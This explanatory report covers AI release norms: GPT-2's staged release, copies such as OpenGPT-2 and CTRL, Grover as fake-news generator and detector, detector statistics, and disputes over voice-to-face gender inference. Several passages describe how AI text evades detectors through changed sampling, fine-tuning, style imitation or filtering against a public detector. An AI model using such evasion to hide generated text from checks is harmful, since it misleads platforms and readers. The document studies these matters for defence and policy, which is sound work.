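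Nvidia published its own language model, Megatron, in August. With 8.3 billion parameters, it was more than five times the size of GPT-2. Nvidia released the training code, which divides the work among many GPUs, but withheld the weights. Cameron, of OpenAI, told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings. Nvidia lost little by withholding the weights, since it sells chips and gains most when customers train their own models. Gokaslan thought that a high-school student with enough money could now train one using Nvidia's code. The release therefore made it much easier to obtain a large model, but only for people who could pay for training.

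Salesforce, which sells business software, went further in September and released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, in full. CTRL was also easier to steer than GPT-2. A user starts it with a "control code" that specifies the kind of text, such as a product review with a given number of stars or a post in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. It can also work from an invented web address. Given a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair when the address was dated 2007, and about Donald Trump and Theresa May when it was dated 2018. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to propagandists, an argument that did not apply to CTRL.

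Salesforce's researchers defended the release in *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019). They wrote that science depends on openness and on letting others repeat the work, and that scientists' voluntary moratoriums had proved inadequate for technologies with so many uses. Instead of a moratorium, they had asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the plan and had worked through scenarios of possible misuse. They also attached a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force. They prepared more than most AI researchers did in 2019, but none of these steps limited who could download the model or what they could do with it. Like the Brown students, they did not contact OpenAI's policy team before the release.

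Several other groups did wait. Hugging Face, then mainly a developer of chatbots, had trained its own version of GPT-2 and said in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that releasing one sooner would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard did not release a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained for work on detection. More of these groups seem to have held back out of courtesy or fear of bad press than because OpenAI's account of the risks persuaded them.

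### The unilateralist's curse

Most of the groups known to have a large model in the summer of 2019 withheld it, but the public still got access to one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any one of several well-meaning groups can take a step alone, the group with the most favourable view of the step determines whether it happens, even if all the others think it is a mistake.

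Suppose that 20 groups have each built a model that would be harmful to release, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. A given group then holds back with a probability of 0.95. If the groups decide independently, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If 20 groups each judge correctly 19 times out of 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one releases the model. With five groups the chance is 23%, and with 100 it is over 99%. For 20 groups, the chance falls to 5% only if each group is wrong no more than about once in 390 cases.

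The papers accepted in 2020 at ICML, one of the main AI conferences, came from nearly 500 organisations, though many of them could not have trained GPT-2. More than half of the papers had only university authors. Shevlane argues that universities have little power to stop a researcher from publishing, whereas companies review papers internally and employ lawyers and press officers who worry about scandal. Salesforce went through much of this process and still decided to publish.

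The calculation is too pessimistic in treating groups' decisions as entirely independent. AI21 Labs disagreed with OpenAI about the danger but still followed its lead, and the more groups do this, the less likely it is that any one of them will release a model against the others' judgment. The calculation also assumes that release would be a mistake. Nobody has documented any serious harm from GPT-2, so Gokaslan, Cohen and Salesforce may have been right about the model. The curse is therefore a poor argument against what they did, but it remains a serious worry for more dangerous models, which is roughly what Shlegeris had told Leahy.

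Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position be more reluctant to act alone than their own judgement suggests. Leahy did something close to this when he gave others more than three weeks to talk him out of releasing his model. He could still change his mind in June because he had not yet released the weights, which nobody can recall once others have downloaded them.

### What the delay was worth

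Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy kept malicious users from downloading a model comparable to the full GPT-2 for about four to seven months. OpenGPT-2 appeared a little over six months after OpenAI's announcement, and CTRL after about seven. The critics correctly predicted that people would copy GPT-2, but the copying took long enough for withholding the model to have some effect.

Staged release mainly held back people with little money or skill. OpenAI's staff reached the same conclusion in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They expected it to hold back low- and mid-level attackers but conceded that motivated ones could build their own model.

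The cost of training GPT-2 has since fallen sharply. In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has been working on rebuilding GPT-2 cheaply, reproduced the full-size model in 24 hours for $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). That was well above Clark's estimate from the month before. A figure of $20 also circulated that year, but it was for the smallest GPT-2, according to Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024).

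In January 2026 Karpathy needed three hours and about $73 to train a model that matched GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests. This is about a 600th of what training GPT-2 cost in 2019, so the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), he credits better chips, software, training methods and data. AI agents have since found further ways to speed up the training (METR, 2026). The software company Apidog reports a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the rental price Karpathy paid.

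At that average rate, the cost would only have halved during the nine months of OpenAI's staged release, and a copy would have cost more than $1,000 until about 2023. The delay therefore ended in August 2019 because Google gave two students half a million dollars' worth of computing and they released their copy, not because prices fell. If GPT-2 had been so large that no sponsor would pay for a student to copy it, the delay might have lasted for years.

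Someone can now train a model of GPT-2's standard for less than the price of a restaurant meal for two, so a defence that relied on keeping such a model secret would no longer work. A delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. Half a year was long enough for the Cornell researchers to run their first survey and for OpenAI to start working on detection, but far too short for the legislation Zelikman had hoped the delay would allow. The United States passed its law against deepfake pornography seven and a half years after the first deepfakes appeared on Reddit.

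## Grover and the claim that publication helps defenders

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly to give others time to prepare defences. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, thought the policy would hinder that work, because researchers needed to study a text generator to build a defence against it. In April 2019 he and colleagues at the university and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research laboratory, began work on Grover, a model that both writes and detects fake news articles. They presented it in late May.

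### How Grover writes an article

GPT-2 simply continues whatever text a user gives it, which makes it hard to aim. A propagandist wants an article that makes a particular claim in the style of a particular newspaper. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, solved this by using the details that accompany every news article: the web domain that published it, the date, the authors and the headline. Grover treats these details and the body of the article as five fields, and learns how likely they are to occur together:

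p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

In Grover's training text, each field of an article starts with one marker and ends with another. To produce a missing field, a program gives Grover the known fields and the missing field's opening marker, then draws words until the closing marker appears. A user might supply a domain, a date and a headline about a link between vaccines and autism. Grover then generates the body, an author's name and a new headline that suits the article better, in that order. It can fill in any field from any others because the training code split each article's fields at random into two groups and trained the model to predict one group from the other.

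Grover otherwise closely resembles GPT-2. It has the same network design and comes in three sizes. The largest, Grover-Mega, has 1.5 billion parameters. The team trained it on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. Gathering the data cost $10,000, and two weeks of training cost another $25,000.

To test how convincing Grover's articles were, the team asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: real news, propaganda from known propaganda sites, and Grover's versions of both. Three people rated each article. The raters preferred real news to Grover's news, but they gave Grover's propaganda an average of 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the human-written originals.

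This was an easy comparison for Grover, since propaganda sites are often badly written. The trustworthiness score also reflects style more than substance, because raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source and rated the believability of its content separately. Grover's propaganda matched its headline, date and author slightly less well than the originals did, a drawback for anyone with a specific message to spread. Still, the result suggests that software could make crude propaganda read like a newspaper article.

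### Grover as a detector

The team turned Grover into a detector by training it further to label articles as human or machine-written, using 5,000 articles by Grover-Mega and 5,000 real ones. On a separate test set, half real and half fake, the largest detector, built from Grover-Mega, classified 92% correctly. Detectors made from GPT-2 and Google's BERT were 70% and 68% accurate, but they had at most 355 million parameters. A Grover detector of that size got 79.5%, so more than half of Grover-Mega's lead came from its size.

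The way Grover picks words makes its text detectable. If it samples from its whole vocabulary, it sometimes picks an odd word. Because it was trained only on human writing, it handles its own mistakes badly, and the text drifts further from normal language as it gets longer. Grover's makers therefore used nucleus sampling, which at each step picks only from the most probable words that together make up a share *p* of the probability, and set *p* at 0.96.

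This leaves a different trace, because people do sometimes use the words that nucleus sampling discards. Suppose that each word of a human article has a probability *p* of being among those the program would keep. The chance that all *n* words are among them is then *p*ⁿ:

0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017

The chance that a person would write a 500-word article without a single unlikely word is about one in 700 million, so an article that long without one is almost certainly machine-written. To spot this, a detector has to identify which words the generator assigned a low probability, and Zellers and colleagues think this is why Grover was the best at detecting its own articles.

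The 92% figure depends on having 5,000 articles from the same generator. A website facing a new propagandist might have only a few dozen. With 16 to 256 examples, supplemented by articles from a smaller Grover, accuracy was about 78%. Without those extra articles it was about 50%, no better than guessing. Detectors of fake video were also less accurate on methods they had not trained on. Grover's accuracy also fell below 81% when the generator was larger than the detector, so an attacker who trained a larger model than any the defenders had would start with an advantage.

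### The case for releasing it

In May the team published Grover's training code, its smaller generators, and detectors of every size. It gave the largest generator, Grover-Mega, only to researchers who asked for it. Zellers told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching their names on Google, and that an educational email address helped. He wasn't worried about the model himself, but thought that releasing it immediately might "rub people the wrong way". In September, two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, the team let anyone download Grover-Mega, on the grounds that similar models were already public.

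The restriction may have been weaker than it looked, because each detector is an adapted copy of a generator. Shevlane asks whether an attacker could have turned the public detector back into the withheld model. The team's project page, *Grover* (2019), acknowledges that strong detectors of disinformation will also be strong generators of it.

In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers argued that Grover could do little damage in its current form, because software could easily detect a long article it had written and a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to keep the text on message. A serious adversary could spend $35,000 on a copy, or more on something better. He thought the real danger would come from larger future models, and that researchers needed the existing ones to prepare. He compared this to threat modelling in computer security, where defenders study the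 attacks an adversary might use. He also rejected the compromise of letting researchers query a model without giving them its weights, because he expected it either to fail to prevent misuse or to hinder research.

Zellers considered Grover safe to release because its output was easy to detect, but he was worried about future models whose output would be hard to detect. This is a problem for his argument, because the easier Grover is to detect, the less researchers can learn from it about those models. He answered that Grover-Mega was the strongest example available, and that others could build on it by trying new subjects and ways of sampling words.

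More than 30 research teams had received Grover-Mega by the time he wrote the essay. The release led to some defensive work. The Middlebury researchers tested Grover on their machine-written extremist texts, and another group used it to detect fake Amazon reviews with 97% accuracy. But the two Brown University students also used Grover's code to build OpenGPT-2.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI was more cautious about detection, although its best detector, released with the full GPT-2, was about 95% accurate. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the detector needed about 70 words of text to exceed 90% accuracy, so it was less reliable on short social media posts.

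A forger could also make the detector less accurate by changing how the program chose words. OpenAI trained one version of the detector on text from top-k sampling, in which the program chooses from a short list of likely words. This version classified about 99% of such text correctly, but did no better than chance when the program could choose any word. Training on text from a third method, nucleus sampling, largely solved the problem, with accuracy of 94% to 97% on text from all three methods.

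Changing the generator's training text was another way to evade detection. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but kept using the original model to detect the output, accuracy fell to 76%. Grover likewise missed most of the text from Middlebury's fine-tuned models.

OpenAI's results also weaken the case for releasing generators. OpenAI built its detector from RoBERTa, a model that reads text in both directions and is poorly suited to writing it. The detector worked better than one of the same size built from GPT-2, which conflicts with Zellers's view that the generator itself is the best defence. To train such a detector, defenders need plenty of the generator's output but not its weights, and OpenAI had been publishing samples of GPT-2's output since May. However, OpenAI's detector still depended on another organisation having released RoBERTa.

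### Why 95% is not enough

In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. This sounds excessive until one considers how rare synthetic text might be. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 posts are synthetic, which makes 1,000 synthetic posts and 99,000 genuine ones, and that a detector is equally accurate on both kinds:

| | 95% accurate | 99.9% accurate |
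|---|---|---|
| Synthetic posts flagged | 950 | 999 |
| Genuine posts flagged | 4,950 | 99 |
| Share of flagged posts that are synthetic | 16% | 91% |

At 95%, about five in six of the flagged posts are genuine. In general, if *r* is the share of posts that are synthetic, *s* the share of synthetic posts that the detector catches, and *f* the share of genuine posts that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged posts that are synthetic is

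*sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

When *r* is small, false alarms matter most, because *f* applies to nearly all the posts. A platform could have people check the 5,900 flagged posts instead of reading all 100,000, but these reviewers would need evidence besides the text. OpenAI suggested looking at how fast somebody writes, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom.

A detector that rarely gives false alarms can be useful even if it misses most synthetic text. In Middlebury's tests, Grover labelled nearly all the genuine text correctly, so flags on even 1% or 2% of an account's posts would be grounds for suspicion.

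Imperfect detectors can also measure how common synthetic text is, provided that researchers know the error rates. If *F* is the share of all posts that a detector flags, a little algebra gives

*r* = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, *F* is 5.9%, so *r* is (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 1%, which is correct. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to more than 5 million web pages. They estimated false alarms partly from pages archived before 2022, when hardly any contained AI text. They concluded that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of the pages that automated programs could collect in August 2026.

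If 24% of the posts in the example were synthetic, about six in seven of the posts the same 95% detector flagged would be synthetic. But this doesn't make fake news easier to find. The share of AI text was highest on the least-connected websites, which belong mainly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. In 2019 a platform could treat news as suspicious just because a machine had written it. Now that so many people use AI for ordinary writing, a correct flag is much weaker evidence that the writer means to deceive.

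### Text detectors in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI inferred from its tests that text from larger models would be harder to detect. This has not been a lasting problem for ordinary English text, because detectors have also improved.

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four AI models write matching ones. The best commercial detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. A RoBERTa detector trained, like OpenAI's, on GPT-2's output wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

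GLTR, another defence from 2019, has held up almost as badly. It shows readers how predictable each word is, and had helped untrained people raise their accuracy at spotting generated text from 54% to 72%. In tests reported in *MELD* (2026), which included attempts at evasion, GLTR used as an automatic detector caught 36% of AI text at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Three commercial detectors caught 93% to 98%.

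General-purpose models can now detect AI-generated text without any special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked such models who had written each text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-generated, as did Pangram's detector. Out of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, though the results are as favourable to its competitors as to its own product.

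At Gemini's rates, a platform with 1,000 synthetic posts and 99,000 genuine ones would catch 970 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 10 genuine posts. Real posts would probably be harder to classify, since the test documents averaged 751 words. Pangram flagged no genuine documents in the test, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.03%, which would mean wrongly flagging about 30 genuine posts. At least on documents like these, both systems now meet OpenAI's 99.9% requirement for recognizing genuine text, but not for catching AI text.

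Detectors do less well when somebody tries to hide the source. Epoch AI, a research group, gave three AI models five passages by a particular author and told them to write something new in the same style. The June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing. The detectors missed at most 1% when the models wrote from a simple prompt. Text that people write and AI then edits is also harder to classify. On a smaller sample, the best general-purpose models labelled the prose of such texts correctly only 77% to 81% of the time, partly because the test counted even very light editing as AI writing.

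Desai and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a detector correlates closely with its general ability, which supports Zellers's belief that good generators make good detectors. But the best detectors in their tests were models whose makers keep the weights private. Defenders can pay to use these models but can't download them, and the models don't need 5,000 examples of a particular forger's work.

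### Weighing attackers against defenders

Better detection helps defenders, but publishing a model may help attackers more. Shevlane and Dafoe call this trade-off the offence-defence balance of scientific knowledge. They argue that AI researchers in 2019, including Grover's makers, borrowed their case for openness from computer security without checking whether it applied.

Their framework covers what attackers gain from a publication, what defenders gain, and whether a good defence exists and can spread. The table applies it to a newly discovered software flaw and to a text generator such as Grover, using the circumstances of 2019:

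| Factor | Software flaw | Text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery | Some governments could build a generator; most spammers and pranksters could not |
| Would attackers share it with one another? | Yes, often as ready-made attack code | Yes, once one of them has the weights |
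| Could attackers use what is published? | With attack code, almost anyone can | Weights take little skill; a paper alone requires programming and money |
| Could attackers exploit the defence? | They can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs | They can test their text on a public detector and discard what it catches |
| Would defenders have known anyway? | Often not, since each flaw is one of many hidden ones | Large platforms employ AI researchers who could work it out |
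| Can defenders use the knowledge? | Yes, it shows the maker what to repair | Yes, if they have the staff and computing power to build detectors |
| Will more people work on a solution? | The software's maker has a clear reason to | Some researchers will, but no single organisation is responsible |
| Does an effective solution exist? | A patch usually removes the flaw completely | Detection works partly; general distrust also harms honest writers |
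| Can the solution spread? | Automatic updates deliver it cheaply | Every platform must install detectors, and readers must change their habits |

Shevlane and Dafoe add that the more harm an attack could do, the more any advantage to attackers or defenders matters. They also tell researchers to disregard the argument that somebody else will publish soon anyway, since every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

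The two cases differ most in their solutions. A software flaw is a mistake, and nobody loses anything when a patch removes it. But people have good reasons to trust a familiar voice on the telephone or a well-written news report, because the trust is usually justified and checking everything would be exhausting. Synthetic text exploits this trust. Readers who protected themselves by believing less of what they read would also believe fewer true reports. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore reject the suggestion that researchers can simply warn the public and let people decide for themselves.

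They also doubt that detection can take the place of a patch. When Grover's makers used their detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. This is a reason not to make a detector freely available. Using a detector everywhere might also require platforms to monitor private conversations and pay for a lot of computing. At the list prices that Desai and colleagues give, checking 1,000 documents of average length costs $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Detection also achieves little if readers don't care who wrote a text, as the research on labelling AI messages suggests.

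Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny, so a release could make misuse worse and still be worthwhile.

### The reply from those who favour openness

Shevlane asked Zellers to imagine releasing 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests to the public. Since this would obviously make the world more dangerous, Shevlane asked, why would releasing Grover and its detector make it safer? Zellers agreed about the guns, but said that researchers should have access to them. He added that if every other person already had a machine gun, the world would need research into better protection.

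The argument for publishing Grover depends on how many attackers could get a similar model anyway. A government or a well-funded criminal group could build one for $35,000 even if researchers kept Grover secret, so secrecy would mainly hinder the people trying to stop them. The argument is strong for such groups but weak for pranksters and small-time spammers.

Supporters of openness can also say that nobody knows how well a defence will work until people try to build it. Today's best detectors hardly ever flag ordinary human writing by mistake, though a cautious reader of OpenAI's 2019 results might have dismissed text detection. Large platforms could have done some of this work alone, but universities and small websites also need defences and have far less money to develop them.

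Shevlane is sceptical of detection as a remedy but accepts much of the case for giving outsiders access. Far more people can study a model outside a laboratory than inside it, and OpenAI's restrictions led Zellers's team and the Brown students to build their own models. But this argument better supports giving a model to researchers on request, as Zellers did with Grover-Mega between May and September, than letting everyone download it. Vetting the requests took a lot of his time, and an impostor with a university email address could probably have passed.

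## Systems that infer gender from voices and faces

In December 2019 researchers argued about a system that draws a speaker's face from a voice recording. Its sharpest critic thought nobody should have built it, whereas the arguments about GPT-2 and Grover were about who should get a finished model and how soon. Two groups had published voice-to-face systems that year. Both systems get a speaker's gender right much more reliably than they reproduce individual features, so they are largely a form of gender inference, in which software assigns a gender to a person from a face, voice, name or text.

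### Speech2Face

Tae-Hyun Oh, Tali Dekel and colleagues presented the first system, *Speech2Face*, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2019. They trained it on millions of clips from educational YouTube videos, showing more than 100,000 speakers. Each clip contains a voice and a face, so nobody had to label the data by hand.

The program first converts up to six seconds of speech into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A neural network called the voice encoder reduces the spectrogram to 4,096 numbers. During training, an existing face-recognition network takes one frame of the same video and produces 4,096 numbers that describe the speaker's face. Training adjusts the voice encoder until its numbers are close to those of the face-recognition network. A third network, the decoder, turns these numbers into a picture of a face looking straight ahead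 with a neutral expression. After training, the program can produce the picture from the recording alone.

The team tested the pictures by running Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, on both the real video frames and the faces generated from speech. The "male" and "female" labels agreed 94% of the time, and the estimated ages also matched well. The ethnicity labels matched well for people whom Face++ called "white" or "Asian" but less well for "black" and "India", probably because the training videos contained fewer such speakers. These results compare one Face++ output with another, so any mistakes Face++ makes about real faces affect them too.

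The faces generated from speech only weakly matched the shape of those generated from photographs. The correlation between them, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.35 for the width of the nose and 0.11 for the width of the jaw. When the team used a voice to search a set of photographs for the speaker, the right person was among the ten closest matches 46% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. That chance rate implies 100 photographs per search, although the paper mentions a database of 5,000. Knowing only the speaker's gender would raise the rate from 10% to about 20%, and age and ethnicity could account for much of the rest of the improvement.

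In a section on ethics, Oh and colleagues wrote that the model draws average-looking faces, and they did not claim that it recovers anyone's real face. They added that anyone who wanted to use it should check that the training data represented the intended users. They also reported some of the model's failures. It gave female features to boys with high voices, and it drew two different faces for an Asian man who spoke the same sentence in English and in Chinese, because it was drawing a typical speaker of each language.

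### The Carnegie Mellon system

Wen, Singh and Raj (2019), of Carnegie Mellon University, described the second system in *Reconstructing faces from voices*, a preprint from May. They presented it at NeurIPS in December as *Face Reconstruction from Voice using Generative Adversarial Networks*. They used far fewer speakers than the Speech2Face team but many examples of each, with 149,354 recordings and 139,572 photographs of 1,225 people.

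A network already trained to recognise speakers reduces each recording to 64 numbers. A generator turns these numbers into a colour picture 64 pixels square. Two other networks evaluate the picture. One estimates whether it is a real photograph, as in the method behind DeepNude, and the other estimates which person in the training data it shows. The generator learns to make pictures that the first network classifies as real and the second matches to the right speaker. After training, the researchers discard these two networks.

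Wen and colleagues tested the system on 189 people whose voices and faces it had never encountered. A gender classifier agreed with the speaker's known gender for 96.5% of the generated faces. In a harder test, the system had to say which of two photographs showed the speaker. It chose correctly 76% of the time, but only 60% of the time when both photographs showed people of the same gender, where guessing would give 50%. If half of the wrong photographs in the first version showed someone of the other gender, the system must have got about 92% of those pairs right:

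½ × 0.92 + ½ × 0.60 ≈ 0.76

Gender therefore accounted for most of what the system had learned about unfamiliar people. The remaining ten points above chance may come from age and ethnicity as well as individual traits. A person listening on the telephone could also guess most of this.

### The dispute after NeurIPS

Soon after the conference, Alex Hanna, a trans woman and sociologist at Google who studies AI ethics, saw the work and tweeted, "What is this hot garbage, #NeurIPS2019?" She asked computer scientists to stop doing what she considered transphobic research. A long argument followed on Twitter, much of it poor. Some critics claimed that a voice reveals nothing about how the speaker looks, which both papers disprove. Some defenders suggested using the software to identify criminals. Quite a few people said they did not understand what was wrong with the work. Hanna later gave four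 objections, which depend on different evidence.

### Gender as a biological measurement

The NeurIPS paper begins by listing gender, age and health among a person's "biophysical parameters". Hanna replied that gender is an identity and does not affect how a voice resonates in the skull.

*Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) distinguishes between sex, gender and gender expression. Sex refers to bodily traits such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy. Gender is how people identify themselves, and gender expression is how they present themselves to others, including through dress and behavior. The three usually match, but transgender people's gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth, and non-binary people do not identify simply as men or women. Software can measure only people's bodies and how they present themselves, not how they identify.

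Researchers had treated gender this way long before the NeurIPS paper. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) reviewed 58 papers that used or developed gender recognition from faces, published between 1995 and 2017 in leading journals and conferences. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having only two values, 72.4% as unchangeable and 60.3% as a matter of physical features. In one paper, the researchers wrote of a picture labelled female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!"

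Keyes often had to infer these assumptions from remarks like that one, and most of the papers not counted as making a given assumption did not discuss it. The figures for unchangeable and physical gender therefore depend on Keyes's judgement. The 94.8% figure for binary gender is more reliable, because a program that can answer only "male" or "female" treats gender as binary whatever its makers believe.

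Wen and colleagues could have answered part of Hanna's objection by writing "sex" instead of "gender". That would have been more accurate about the vocal tract, but the output would still not have measured biology alone, because the system also learns from how people speak and wear their hair. The researchers say that the voice presumably does not predict the hair in the pictures, and that the generator adds it because it tends to occur with other features.

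### Errors on transgender people

Hanna expected the system to work less well on trans people's voices. Neither voice-to-face team reported testing this, so her objection was a prediction. The best evidence for it concerns photographs rather than voices.

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested commercial services that any programmer could rent. They collected 2,450 clear portraits that people had posted publicly on Instagram with one of seven hashtags naming their own gender, 350 for each. Four of the services offered gender classification. The table gives the share of each group that they classified correctly:

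| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% | 0% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

On average, the services misclassified about 30% of trans men and 2% of men who used #man. The last column contains zeros because the services could only answer male or female. The exact gap is uncertain, because people who publicly label themselves as trans may differ from those who do not, and some people who used #man or #woman may also have been trans, but the gap appeared in all four services. A system that analyzes voices could easily make the same kind of mistake, especially as Speech2Face already drew high-voiced boys as girls.

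In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported a similar problem with skin colour. Commercial gender classifiers had error rates of up to 34.7% for dark-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for light-skinned men. Training on more varied faces can reduce that gap, and in 2020 researchers from Harvard and the software company Autodesk proposed a similar remedy for gender, using new collections of LGBTQ and non-binary faces. Keyes called their paper's conception of gender contradictory and dangerous, according to VentureBeat's *Study describes facial recognition system designed to identify non-binary people* (2020).

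Software that reliably recognised trans people would make fewer mistakes about them, but it would also let others identify them without their consent. Better training data can therefore address Hanna's worry about accuracy, but the more accurate software would increase the risk of surveillance, which also worries her.

### The harm of a wrong picture

Hanna also described how an error in such research might end up harming someone. She imagined the police looking for a trans person and publishing a composite picture made from the person's voice. "You have your old face following you around the Internet," she said. She called this a representational harm, meaning that the way the picture portrays someone is itself harmful, even if it has no further consequences.

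Keyes gives more everyday examples. Some researchers had proposed billboards that would advertise cars to men and dresses to women, so a trans man might see one switch to dresses as he approached. Others had proposed cameras that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a public toilet. Trans people already faced harassment and calls to the police there, and the cameras would automate the accusation that they were in the wrong place. Keyes also cites research linking misgendering, or referring to people with gendered terms that don't fit them, with lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma.

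We don't know how often any of this happened, since most such products were still prototypes in 2018. Scheuerman and colleagues add that a correct label might please some trans people. They found an Instagram post by a trans woman who was feeling bad about her body that day, and the services had described her photograph as "lady" and "girl". But relying on these services for comfort is risky, because they mislabel so many trans people.

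### Surveillance

Wen and colleagues had themselves suggested a police use for the system. They called it "more appropriate in a voice-forensic setting", that is, for analysing recordings in investigations, than their earlier system, which needed clean recordings of people reading a set text.

Software that generates a face from a recorded voice has a flaw that would affect everybody if police used it to identify speakers. An officer who hears a recording can write down "man, perhaps forty". The software turns roughly the same information into a face with a particular nose, jaw and haircut, most of which is made up. Someone who sees the picture can't tell which parts came from the voice, and could accuse an innocent person who resembles it. During the Twitter argument, one researcher asked whether companies selling such a product to the police would tell them that it could be completely wrong.

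### Singh's reply, and the case for studying correlations

Rita Singh, one of the senior researchers on the NeurIPS paper, defended its use of two gender categories. She wrote in an email to a journalist that thousands of papers in hundreds of fields had separated their results by gender. The journalist then showed her a tweet that asked readers to imagine the software depicting them the way they would least like to look. "I can see why this is disturbing," Singh replied. She thought it might reassure people that the pictures were low-resolution and showed speakers as male or female, never as transgender.

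Singh was right that her group had done nothing unusual, and it was a little unfair to blame one paper for a whole field's habit. But Keyes had documented that same habit as evidence of the problem. Singh's point that the pictures never show anyone as transgender means that the system would not reveal that someone is trans, but this does little to help a trans woman whom the software draws as a man. The low resolution was a temporary limit. By June 2020 another group had published *Speech Fusion to Face*, which described methods for making clearer pictures from voices.

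Other researchers made a broader defence. One wrote that it would be disappointing if scientists could not investigate correlations, provided they did so ethically. Defenders argued that voices and faces are related, and that psychologists had already shown people can match unfamiliar voices to faces at better than chance. They also argued that measuring how much a voice reveals could help people protect their privacy. Hanna disagreed and said this line of research "shouldn't exist".

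The audit by Scheuerman and colleagues suggests how such research might be done ethically. They also ran people's faces through gender classifiers without asking each person, but they took gender from what people said about themselves, stored no usernames, deleted the photographs afterwards and never published the collection. The answer to their research question could also help the people in the pictures. A study of voices and faces could follow the same rules and report correlations without building a system that draws suspects' faces, although it would probably attract less attention at a machine-learning conference.

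Companies were already selling software that claimed to judge job applicants by their faces or recognise terrorists from mug shots. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that researchers lose credibility in objecting to such products when leading conferences accept papers like this one.

The critics also made mistakes, so a poster and a few angry tweets are a bad basis for deciding what others may study. Another paper at the same conference predicted the political leaning of news outlets from the photographs they published. At least two prominent researchers condemned it because they thought it predicted people's politics from their faces, and withdrew their criticism after somebody explained that it didn't.

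### Sexual orientation and ethnicity

The best-known earlier dispute of this kind was about sexual orientation. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, then both at Stanford, published a study of software that guesses whether someone is gay from photographs on a dating site. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, it identified the gay man 81% of the time, and the figure for women was 71%.

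Those figures make the software sound more reliable than it would be in use, because most people are straight. In a sample of 1,000 men of whom 70 were gay, Wang and Kosinski had the program pick the 100 most likely to be gay, using five photographs of each man. Only 47 of those 100 were gay, but a government willing to persecute gay men might use the program despite its errors.

John Leuner repeated the study in 2019 with new photographs, and the software again did better than chance, even when the pictures were heavily blurred. The software may therefore have relied partly on lighting, grooming and style, much as the voice-to-face systems draw on language and accent.

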